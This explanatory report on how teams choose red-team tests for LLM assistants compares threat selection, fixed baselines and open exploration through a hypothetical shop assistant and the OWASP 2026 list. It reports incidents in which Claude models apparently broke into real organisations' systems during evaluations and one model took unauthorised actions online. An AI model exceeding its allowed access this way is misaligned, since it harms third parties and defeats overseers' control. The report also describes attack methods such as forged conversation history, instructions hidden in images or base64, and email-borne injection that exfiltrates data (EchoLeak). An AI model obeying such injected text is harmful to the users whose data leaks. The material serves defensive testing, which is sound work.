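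The more serious problem is that the assistant could pass a general test suite and still grant refunds above the shop's limits. No general suite contains those limits, so an assistant that resisted every jailbreak in the suite might still give in to a customer who argued politely.

Supporters of baselines can fairly reply that baselines are meant as a minimum. The shop can still add its own refund tests after running the common ones. In practice, though, a manager who sees a complete-looking report may conclude that the work is finished, especially if a customer or certifier asks for nothing more.

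### Why let testers explore

Attackers can't see a team's exclusion records and don't have to use the attacks in its test suite. They start with a goal and look for a way to reach it. People who favour exploration think testers should do the same.

Suppose the shop gives a tester a week and asks her to obtain a refund she isn't owed. A fixed suite may well send attack texts through the stored conversation that the browser returns with each question. The tester watches the traffic and notices that this conversation includes the assistant's earlier answers. She edits one of them to say that a manager has approved a full refund, then asks the assistant to confirm the amount. She got the idea from seeing how this website works, and might not have thought of it beforehand.

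Documents can still help an explorer by giving her claims to test. If a diagram shows only the nightly import writing to the search index, she can try to find something else that writes to it, whereas a colleague deciding what to exclude could use the same diagram as a reason to drop indirect injection.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI red team draws eight lessons from more than 80 of its own operations, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

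The team chose its targets by asking what a system could do and where people would use it, considering what harm might follow, and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. This is close to selection, which the paper's first lesson explicitly supports. Large models can often read base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions in it. A small model that cannot read base64 is safe from that trick, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider testing for it a waste of resources. They also say that risk depends on use, since a model that summarises patients' records poses greater risks than the same model helping someone to write fiction.

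Other lessons favour exploration. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, in which testers score models on a prepared set of questions. Such sets measure harms that have already been defined, so they can miss new harms that come with new abilities. In one operation, the team tested whether a model could talk people into risky behaviour. They connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to build a prototype of an automated telephone scam. A set of written questions would have shown much less of what the model could do in that setup.

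They also argue that people remain essential, because some judgements need expert knowledge, familiarity with a culture or emotional intelligence. One example is how a chatbot answers a user in distress. An automated marker can check for forbidden words, but it may not detect that a reply is cold.

Another lesson is that language models add new security risks while older ones persist. The team found that an AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made video and make the service send requests to the company's internal systems. That flaw has little to do with AI, and a tester who worked only from a list of AI threats could easily have missed it. BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the abstract of a talk about the same team's work, says that prompt injection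 gets the attention but traditional security failures still have "top billing". It mentions login credentials left in the source code of one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

The lesson that attackers don't need advanced mathematics supports both selection and exploration. In one case, the team put harmful instructions into an image as visible text and found that the model followed them more readily than when they were typed as ordinary text. A baseline of typed prompts would not have revealed the problem, but a team that had listed the system's entry points would have known to test images, and a curious tester might have tried one.

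All of this evidence comes from one team describing its employer's products. The team calls its insights "qualitative" in an earlier workshop version of the paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024). It did not compare its findings with those of a second team using a checklist on the same products, so the paper cannot show how many of these flaws a good baseline would have found, or at what cost. The cases do show that unscripted work by specialists finds serious flaws. It is much less certain that a smaller company without such specialists would get similar results.

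### Testing the model and testing the system

Exploration can also be too narrow. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in a model and neglects the people, software and decisions around it. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which attacks the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement.

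In a micro-level exercise for the shop, testers would try to make the supplier's model say something it shouldn't. In a macro-level exercise, they would start much earlier, by asking whether the shop needs an AI assistant for refund questions at all and what that assistant must never do. Later, they would examine how staff approve changes to the help pages and whether anyone watches for odd behaviour. When the shop retires the assistant, they would ask who still holds the customers' logs. Several of these questions have no matching attack text, so testers would answer them by talking to people.

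Majumdar and colleagues want each level to guide the other. For example, if a shop's staff say customers often paste in offers from discount websites, the people testing the model should try pasted text. If the model treats such offers as genuine, the shop may need to reconsider letting it discuss refunds.

Their argument also gives the baseline view some support. They think testers could structure and automate much of what is now called AI red teaming, and they want organisations to combine red teaming with other forms of testing. They support their case with reasoning and history but no experiment, and they acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not work as well on systems whose behaviour varies between runs. The breadth of their proposal is also a problem, because a team that must examine everything from business motives to data destruction will have trouble deciding what to postpone.

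*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse fixed sets of adversarial prompts. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw red teaming as exploration or as classification (sorting outputs into harmful and harmless). Some wrote prompts from scratch, some adapted existing sets, and others drew on people's conversations with models.

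Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that these practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. They point out that harm can arise over several turns of a conversation, or between languages and cultures, which a set of single prompts won't reveal. They also compare four widely used test sets, which differ in size and in how they define harm. AdvBench has 500 adversarial strings and defines harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints. HarmBench has about 2,400 cases sorted by a standard list of harms, such as violence and hate. The same assistant could do well on one and badly on the other. A baseline therefore contains earlier choices about what matters, which nobody revisits when the tests run. The study's 22 interviews can show how such choices arise, but not how common each one is across the industry.

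### Why exploration is hard to repeat or finish

If the shop's tester finds nothing in a week, the manager cannot rule out that someone else would have succeeded on the first morning. The shop also cannot repeat the exercise exactly after the next release, because the tester now knows the system and may have changed her ideas. If her findings fall from six to two, the assistant may have improved, or she may have run out of things to try.

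People use the term "red teaming" loosely, which also makes a clean report harder to interpret. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry cases and a large body of research and found no settled answer to what AI red teaming means or how to do it. They see value in it, but they think presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also differed. People at outsourcing firms described their work as simulated attacks to detect technical risks, while others compared it to content moderation or to guarding the system against harmful information.

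Teams can make exploration more orderly by setting a goal and a number of days in advance, recording every attempt, and having two people work separately. Suppose one tester finds eight flaws and the other finds six, with four in common. Together they have found ten. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12, leaving two to find. That estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both people tend to notice the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

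So a team can use the method to learn that much remains to be found, but not to prove that nothing does. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept the general point in their final lesson, which is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. A company still has to choose a release date, and exploration alone gives it no rule for doing so.

### How teams combine the three

Few practitioners use only one approach. Microsoft's team chose targets by likely harm, used automated tools to cover more ground, and left the work that needed judgement to people. The procedure in the OWASP AI Exchange also combines approaches. A team first sets its objectives, including any compliance requirements, and studies the system. It then identifies threats, develops attack scenarios and unusual cases, and runs them by hand or automatically.

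The shop could combine the approaches without a large staff. On every release, it would run a small automated baseline that includes the image-link test and attempts to write to the search index. It would spend more effort on the threats that apply, using refund requests tailored to its own limits. Before the first launch, and again after a major change such as adding an email tool, it would pay a skilled tester for a few days of unscripted testing.

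The team should use results from each of the three to update the others. If the tester succeeds by editing an answer in the browser's stored conversation, the shop can turn her attack into a fixed test and run it on every later release. If the baseline shows that the chat window now displays images, the team has to reopen an exclusion. An exclusion that rests on a fact nobody has been able to verify is a good place for the tester to start. The baseline grows over time, so someone also has to remove tests that no longer give the team useful information.

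When time runs short, the team has to decide which tests to cut. A low-risk internal tool may need little more than the baseline and a review of its permissions. An agent that can move money is worth testing with unscripted attacks even if that delays the launch, because it can take many different sequences of actions, which makes it more likely that there are attack routes nobody has listed.

### Where the views still disagree

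**Trust in documentation.** Supporters of selection believe a team can rely on records to rule out threats if it checks the facts behind each exclusion. Supporters of a baseline expect records to be wrong often enough to justify tests that ignore them. Supporters of open exploration read the records for ideas and assume that the interesting flaws lie where the designers misunderstood their own system. The disagreement depends largely on how often documents match the release under test and how easily a team can find out when they don't.

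**The value of published lists.** Selecting threats for each system and using a fixed baseline both draw on published lists, so both may miss a threat that no list includes. Every system that uses the same baseline then has the same gap. Advocates of open exploration argue that lists record attacks that have already happened. Yet Microsoft's team, which found the FFmpeg flaw by looking beyond AI, found a kind of flaw that conventional software testers have known for years. A list for ordinary software might have led another team to it. Better use of existing lists could therefore achieve some of what people credit to exploration.

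The meaning of a clean result depends on how the tests were chosen. If the team selected the threats, a clean result means that no attack succeeded among those it judged relevant, which is reassuring only if its judgement was sound. If the team used a fixed baseline, the system withstood the same tests that are given to others of its kind. That is useful to an auditor or a buyer, but the tests may not cover the system's own worst case. After open exploration, a clean result means that particular people failed to break in during the time they had, so a manager needs to know who they were, how long they spent and what they tried.

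## Whether documentation and earlier results still describe the release

The records a team uses to choose its tests may have been wrong from the start, or the system may have changed since they were written. Either way, the team can leave out tests it needs. After a change, it may also rely on earlier results that no longer hold.

Most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), a paper about checking AI systems against several sets of rules at once.

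### What audits of published documentation found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They include 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms that companies use to build agents for their own work. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing public for 227 of them (17%). Of the 240 entries on eight safety topics, which included guardrails, third-party testing and known incidents, 135 (56%) had no public information.

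Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. The platforms for building agents had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat applications. A company that builds its assistant on such a platform therefore starts with little public evidence about the platform's safety.

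A supplier's tests of the underlying model cannot fill this gap, because they leave out the agent's tools and permissions. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. (The paper is inconsistent about system cards: its main findings name four products with a card of their own, while a case study counts two.)

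These figures cover only public information, and only four companies sent substantive comments when the researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries. Some developers may therefore hold good records that they show to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The sample also excludes tools that companies build for internal use, such as the personnel assistant.

Documentation of the models is also patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. The average was about 41 out of 100, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers have since changed both the criteria and the set of companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

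The detail about test results matters more to a security team than the average. Companies usually publish evaluations of their models but often leave out what an outsider would need to reproduce them. A customer who reads that a model resisted most jailbreaks may be unable to repeat the test on the version they use. None of the companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests.

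*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so a program that searches for one heading would miss most of the usage information.

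The same study claims that developers rarely update documentation when they change a model, and that version records are haphazard or missing. This would be the most important finding for anyone reusing old results, but the researchers give no count to support it. Their scorecard awards only 3 out of 100 points for a model's version and version history, so a developer could score 97 without telling customers which version they are using or how it differs from the last one.

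Mamirov and colleagues also used language models to score 50 models against this scorecard. xAI's models averaged about 80%, although Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. The two studies measured different things, as Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the points to safety evaluations and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues also ask at length about training data, computing power and the effects of a model's use. A team should therefore ignore the overall score and look for the specific facts it relies on to exclude threats from testing.

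Model cards would leave gaps even if developers filled in every section. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards with AI ethics guidelines and found that developers concentrate on capabilities and reliability. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies adopting a model also need information about the system around it. Even a complete card for the shop's model would not cover who can write to the shop's search index, and the decision not to test release 1.0 for indirect prompt injection depended on who had that access.

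These audits all measure how much developers have written down. None compares the documents with running systems, so a team cannot learn from them how often a documented fact is false.

### The score of 0.93 for Mistral Small 3.1

In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Karagjaur (2025) reviewed 45 sources and sorted the attacks they describe into 13 classes with 24 variants. Karagjaur linked these threats to a system's assets, the things worth protecting, then mapped the threat model onto Mistral Small 3.1, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, and gave the match a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.00. The score rates that match, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of good documentation.

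The score means that six of the threat model's seven system assets were fully represented in the real system. It is consistent with half marks for the seventh, since 6.5 ÷ 7 is about 0.93. The score therefore measures how well a general diagram fits one model. Mistral's documentation could have been much thinner or fuller without changing the score, as long as Karagjaur could still identify the parts.

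The mapping still helps a team choose tests, because it shows that a general threat model can be matched to a real product part by part. It also confirms that the parts exist, which testers want to know first. But two companies running the same model would get nearly the same score, even if one of them let every employee edit the files its assistant reads.

### EchoLeak and the assumption that displaying an answer is safe

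In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The attack worked when Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, even if the employee had not clicked on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that Microsoft had in place for Copilot: a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming material, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. Displaying an answer could still send data out, because the filter did not recognise every form of link and one of the approved Microsoft services could itself fetch material from other addresses. Anyone who relied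 on the safeguards would have assumed that this could not happen.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, but a tester who excluded data theft for that reason would have been wrong. The shop's exclusion for links in release 1.0 is stronger because a window that displays only plain text does not have to recognise dangerous links, though the exclusion still depends on nobody changing the window.

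Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The case shows that competent engineers can get a boundary wrong in a major product. It does not show how often this happens or that anyone lost data as a result.

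The same paper describes a related attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The data left from the supplier's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's computers might have recorded nothing. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests. A team that checks for leaks only by watching the browser, as the shop does with its image-link test, would miss this leak.

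### Anthropic's evaluations and the assumption that there was no internet

Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models with exercises in which they must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation and had no internet access.

In some cases, they did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular. As a result, Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing its account in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

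Both companies had assumed the environment was isolated, and the prompt repeated this as fact. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The shop should do the same kind of check before testing a tool that sends emails, or its test copy might email real customers.

Reading a sample of results would have been a poor substitute for that check. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the intrusions in six of them, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including even one. The full review did not find every case either. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found another from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

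Even an accurate record of the boundary does not show how a model will behave inside it. In a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the misconfigured evaluations. In its later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve without leaving the permitted systems.

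The models in the July disclosure ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but that claim is about a different release from the one that caused the incidents. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the claim without the logs. Any team that tests a system with its filters off and ships it with them on has to run the attacks again on the shipped version to learn whether the filters block them.

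### Release 1.1 of the support assistant

Even facts that were right for one release can be wrong for the next. Suppose the shop launches release 1.1. Customers can log in and ask about their orders, which the assistant looks up in the shop's database. The assistant also reads emails sent to the support address and can write to any address through a send-email tool. The supplier, model, help pages and chat window stay the same, but staff have rewritten the system prompt to explain the new tools.

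| Threat | Position in release 1.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Result expires | A manipulated assistant can now look up orders and send emails, and the system prompt is new |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Result expires | The text to protect has changed, and it could now leave by email |
| Leak of customers' messages | Result expires | The logs now also contain emails and order details |
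| Resource exhaustion | Result expires | Anyone can send emails, and one email may trigger several tool calls |
| Indirect prompt injection | Exclusion falls | Outsiders write the emails that the assistant reads |
| Misuse of tools | Exclusion falls | The assistant now has tools |
| Working code or links in answers | Exclusion survives for chat but falls for email | The chat window still displays plain text, but a recipient's mail program may display links and images |
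| Leak of retrieved documents | Exclusion survives for the help pages only | The help pages are still public, but order records are private |
| Model poisoned before delivery | Supplier's evidence survives | The shop uses the same version of the model |
| Tampering with the running model | Supplier's evidence survives | The same supplier hosts it |

The new features might also let one customer obtain another's order details, a threat that had no row in release 1.0. Login gives some protection in the chat window, where it identifies the customer, but it does not protect against an email with a forged sender address unless the shop also checks where the email came from.

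Release 1.1 meets all the conditions of the lethal trifecta. Outsiders can get text to the model, the model can reach private data, and the email tool can send that data anywhere. The shop could partly remove the last condition by having ordinary software restrict the tool to the address on the customer's account. A tester could then check the restriction by trying to send an email to another address through the tool, without first having to get the model to attempt it.

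Some of the small checks from release 1.0 need repeating even though what they tested has not changed. For example, the shop tried to edit a help page from an account without staff rights and could not. Login has since introduced customer accounts, and nobody has tried to edit a help page from one.

In this release, change-based selection removes no runs beyond those that ordinary selection already removed. There are now 11 threats and five entry points, the earlier four plus incoming email. With 50 attacks and ten repeats for each combination, the full suite would take 11 × 5 × 500, or 27,500 runs. The shop has to test nine threats through four entry points, leaving out only the retrieved help pages, which takes 18,000 runs. None of the old results for these nine threats still holds, so the shop has to do all 18,000. Selection reduces the number of runs by about 35%, compared with 80% for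 release 1.0.

### Smaller changes, and changes nobody announces

Most releases change much less than this one. The table starts from release 1.1 and takes one change at a time.

| Change | What to reopen or repeat | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model swap | All results that depend on how the model responds; exclusions based on what the old model couldn't do; the supplier's evidence | Checks of permissions and of the chat window |
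| Edit to the system prompt | Tests of injection, prompt extraction and refund limits | Permission checks and the supplier's evidence about the model |
| New retrieval source | Indirect injection; leaks of retrieved documents; checks of who can write to the source | Checks of the email tool's limits and of the chat window |
| Supplier's unannounced model update | The same as for a model swap, as soon as the shop notices | The same as for a model swap |

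Replacing the model can invalidate a decision to skip a test, even if the shop's own software stays the same. Microsoft's red team considered it a waste to test a small model with base64 text that it could not decode. If the shop replaces such a model with a larger one, the attack becomes possible even though no permissions have changed. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect because it also changes the model, so the shop should treat a fine-tuned model as new even if the supplier keeps the old name.

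A prompt edit can add risk even if it takes staff only a minute to make. If a manager adds a sentence asking the assistant to be generous with loyal customers, the tools and permissions stay the same, but a customer may find it easier to argue for a refund above the limit. The risk from a new retrieval source depends mainly on who writes the material. If the shop adds customer reviews to the search index, every reviewer can get text into other customers' sessions.

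Changing one part of a system can have little effect on its behaviour. Karagjaur tested Mistral Small 3.1 on 100 prompts from a public jailbreak collection, with and without an official safety measure. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output without the measure and 70% with it. A team that dropped its jailbreak tests because its records showed the measure was enabled would have made a serious mistake. The test covers one model and at most 100 prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

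Anthropic's three models also responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model eventually stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, because the models were working on different exercises.

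Neither result isolates the effect of a new model version. Karagjaur kept the model and changed the safeguard, and Anthropic's models differed in both version and task. To measure the effect, a team would run the same attacks on the old and new models, with the same prompt, tools and filters, and repeat each attack several times. The shop can do this when it plans a swap, if the supplier still offers the old version.

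A company cannot plan for a change it doesn't know about. For example, Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and published the advisory in June. Customers had nothing to install. A company that tested Copilot in April and again in late May would have tested two different systems under the same name. This change was an improvement, but a supplier can make a system worse in the same way.

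Where a supplier offers fixed model versions, the shop can pin its assistant to one and decide when to move. Otherwise it can run a small set of attacks every night and watch for a jump in failures. Suppose the assistant normally fails 4% of attacks, and the shop runs 100 each night with an alarm set at nine or more failures. If attempts are independent, chance alone would set off the alarm about once in 50 nights. If an update raised the failure rate to 12%, the alarm would go off on the first night about 86% of the time. A smaller rise, say from 4% to 6%, would usually take much longer to notice. The nightly run also does not test attacks outside the set.

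### What the ETSI standard and the AI Act ask for

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It gives separate duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain one. The shop is probably both, because it built an assistant around someone else's model and runs it.

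| Situation | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed setting | Developers and operators address the resulting risks in their threat modelling | They review the threat model regularly in any case |
| Use of a released model | Developers and operators rerun evaluations on it | |
| Before deployment | Operators test the system with developers' support | Both use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers share their findings |
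| Documentation | Developers keep an audit trail of the design and maintenance plans | They record limits, guardrails and likely failures, and log changes to system prompts |
| Model update | Operators tell users beforehand | Developers help operators to evaluate the change, for example with early access and versioned interfaces |

The standard's most important provision on changes to a running system recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and carry out new security testing. The standard does not define a major update. Release 1.1 would surely count, and a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt would not. A sentence about generous refunds falls somewhere in between, so the shop would have to decide whether it counts.

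The requirement about settings is firmer. It calls for threat modelling of every new or updated setting at any stage of a system's life, though the team may then conclude that no new test is necessary. Together, these provisions are closest to change-based selection for small changes and full retesting for large ones. The draft of OWASP's verification standard is stricter and would require even low-risk applications to run their suite of attacks on every model update or release.

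The standard also addresses the poor documentation found in the audits. An operator may use a poorly documented component, but has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put protections in place. This gives the shop a reason to ask its supplier for version records before signing a contract, while it still has some influence. ETSI required national standards bodies to adopt the standard by 30 September 2026, but adoption does not make it law.

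Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems are legally required to include in their technical documentation. They must give the system's version and explain how it relates to previous versions. They must also list the versions of relevant software and any update requirements, describe relevant changes over the system's life, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A tester could use these entries to see which version a result belongs to, but the annex does not specify which tests to repeat.

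These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the personnel assistant might if recruiters use it to assess job applicants.

### Full retesting or change-based selection

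The best argument for full retesting is that an edit meant to change one behavior can also change others, because the model receives everything as one text. The new instructions about order lookup might make the assistant less careful about refunds, even though nobody changed the refund rules, and a team that repeats only the order tests would miss this.

Change-based selection can also repeat mistakes made when the team excluded threats, because the team uses the same records for both decisions. If a diagram omits the connection between the review database and the search index, the team will leave out indirect injection at the start and see no reason to test it when the review database changes. Full retesting does not rely on the diagram to decide what a change affects.

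Running the full suite for each release mainly takes up people's time. Its 27,500 runs would take about 38 hours of computer time at five seconds each, which a company could manage every week by running several at once. But if one answer in 20 needs a human reader, each release produces 1,375 answers to read. At a minute per answer and one release a week, reading them would take nearly 1,200 hours a year, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. A small company will not keep this up for long, and readers miss problems when they are tired.

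A sensible compromise is to run all the automated tests on every release but have staff read only the answers whose outcome changed since the previous release, plus a random sample of the rest. The shop can reserve new attacks and unscripted testing for the parts that a change affects. For a change as large as release 1.1, or a new model, it should also repeat the work that needs people. This takes more work than selecting tests only by what changed, but it does not rely entirely on the shop's understanding of its own system.

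Companies could settle much of the disagreement with data they already collect. A company would run the full suite on a long series of releases and, before looking at the results, write down which tests a change-based rule would have chosen. Suppose that across 50 releases, the system failed 200 tests it had previously passed. If the rule would have chosen 196 of those tests and the other four failures were trivial, the extra runs would be hard to justify. If the rule would have missed 40 failures, including one that exposed customers' orders, the company should keep full retesting. The company would also have to run the suite twice on an unchanged release to see how often results differ by chance, because a model's answers vary.

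The other missing figure is how often documented facts are false, which a company can measure with less effort. It can randomly select facts it recorded as reasons for excluding threats, such as "only staff can edit the help pages", and test each one on the running system. If it checks 60 and finds none false, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of all such facts are false. If six are false, it has good reason to test threats that its records had ruled out.

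## Whether catalogues and rankings lead testers to the right threats

A team with accurate records of how its system works still needs a list of threats to compare with them. Many teams take that list from a catalogue. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications also ranks its entries, so a team short of time may start at the top and stop when time runs out. That makes sense only if the ranking reflects the dangers to the team's own system.

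### The 2026 list

OWASP dates the current edition 3 August 2026. Eight of the ten entries changed places from the 2025 edition.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against its developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it |
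| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or freedom to act than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Tampered or unreliable models, data and components from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data that changes what a model learns or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use that stops the service or runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong or misleading output that people or software act on |
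| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Disclosure of instructions and other text that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search indexes behind RAG |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

Earlier editions relied on votes by hundreds of practitioners on which risks mattered most. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built text classifiers to sort the records into categories. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

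The vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders argue that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. They say a quarter is still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

### How the weighting moves an entry

The table below shows how this can happen, using five invented entries with invented scores out of 100. The combined score is 75% of the vote score plus 25% of the incident score.

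| Entry | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 71.25 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 45.00 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 38.75 |
| E | 38 | 40 | 38.50 |

Voters ranked C last, but its incident score moves it up two places to third. A stays first despite ranking last on incidents, but B would overtake it if incidents counted for 28% instead of 25%. With equal weights, A would fall to third.

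Entry A resembles prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to OWASP's own account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This also suggests that OWASP did not simply average the two rankings. With these weights, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would average 3.5, so an entry that came second on both, averaging 2, would rank above it. OWASP probably combined scores of some kind, in which case the size of prompt injection's lead among voters mattered as well as its rank.

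Readers cannot tell from the invented scores how close the real result was. OWASP could help them judge this by publishing the ranking under several weights. For example, if prompt injection still came first with incidents weighted at 40%, the choice of 25% would hardly matter.

### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block prompt injection and so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published by the application security vendor Invicti, accepts this explanation and treats the low count as a measure of how much companies spend on defence.

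The explanation is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because the number would be low whether the threat was rare or well defended against. Other statements by OWASP's supporters also do not fit it well. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti calls attacks hidden in images, audio and video "mostly undefended", so defences cannot explain why few of those attacks are recorded.

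The claims are compatible if companies mainly prevent the damage from injections rather than the injections themselves. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's AI assistant to promise a large refund, but the payment software rejects any refund above a set limit. The injection has succeeded, but the shop has lost nothing, so nobody is likely to report it.

Victims may also fail to notice the attack. Two of the organisations in the Anthropic incidents, for example, had not noticed the intrusion. A recruiter misled by a hidden line in a CV sees only a favourable summary that looks like any other. Someone who loses confidential data is more likely to find out, because the data may turn up elsewhere. Under-reporting could therefore reduce the count for injection more than the count for disclosure.

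Public vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in named products, with the versions affected. If a customer talks one shop's assistant into a bad promise, there may be no product flaw to list. Prompt injection does get listed when it affects a widely used product, as EchoLeak did. But such an entry shows only that somebody found a weakness, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak. Adding these entries to reports of actual harm produces a total that is hard to interpret.

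Classification may be the most important problem. A diagram in the 2026 document arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the resulting harm. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) explains the diagram in detail, and *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (DCOD, 2026) lists the entries in each ring.

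| Part of an attack | Entries |
|---|---|
| Way in | Prompt injection, supply chain, data and model poisoning |
| What makes it worse | Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, improper output handling |
| Resulting harm | Sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption, misinformation |

Many incidents belong in more than one row. Someone could reasonably classify EchoLeak in at least three ways, because it began with injected instructions, used the way Copilot displayed links and images, and could have ended in the theft of confidential data.

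Suppose 100 incidents begin with prompt injection. Data leaks in 60 of them, an agent does something damaging in 30, and the report mentions only the injection in the other ten. A classifier that gives each incident one label, based on the harm described, will count ten prompt injections, while one that can give several labels may count all 100, even though the defences are the same.

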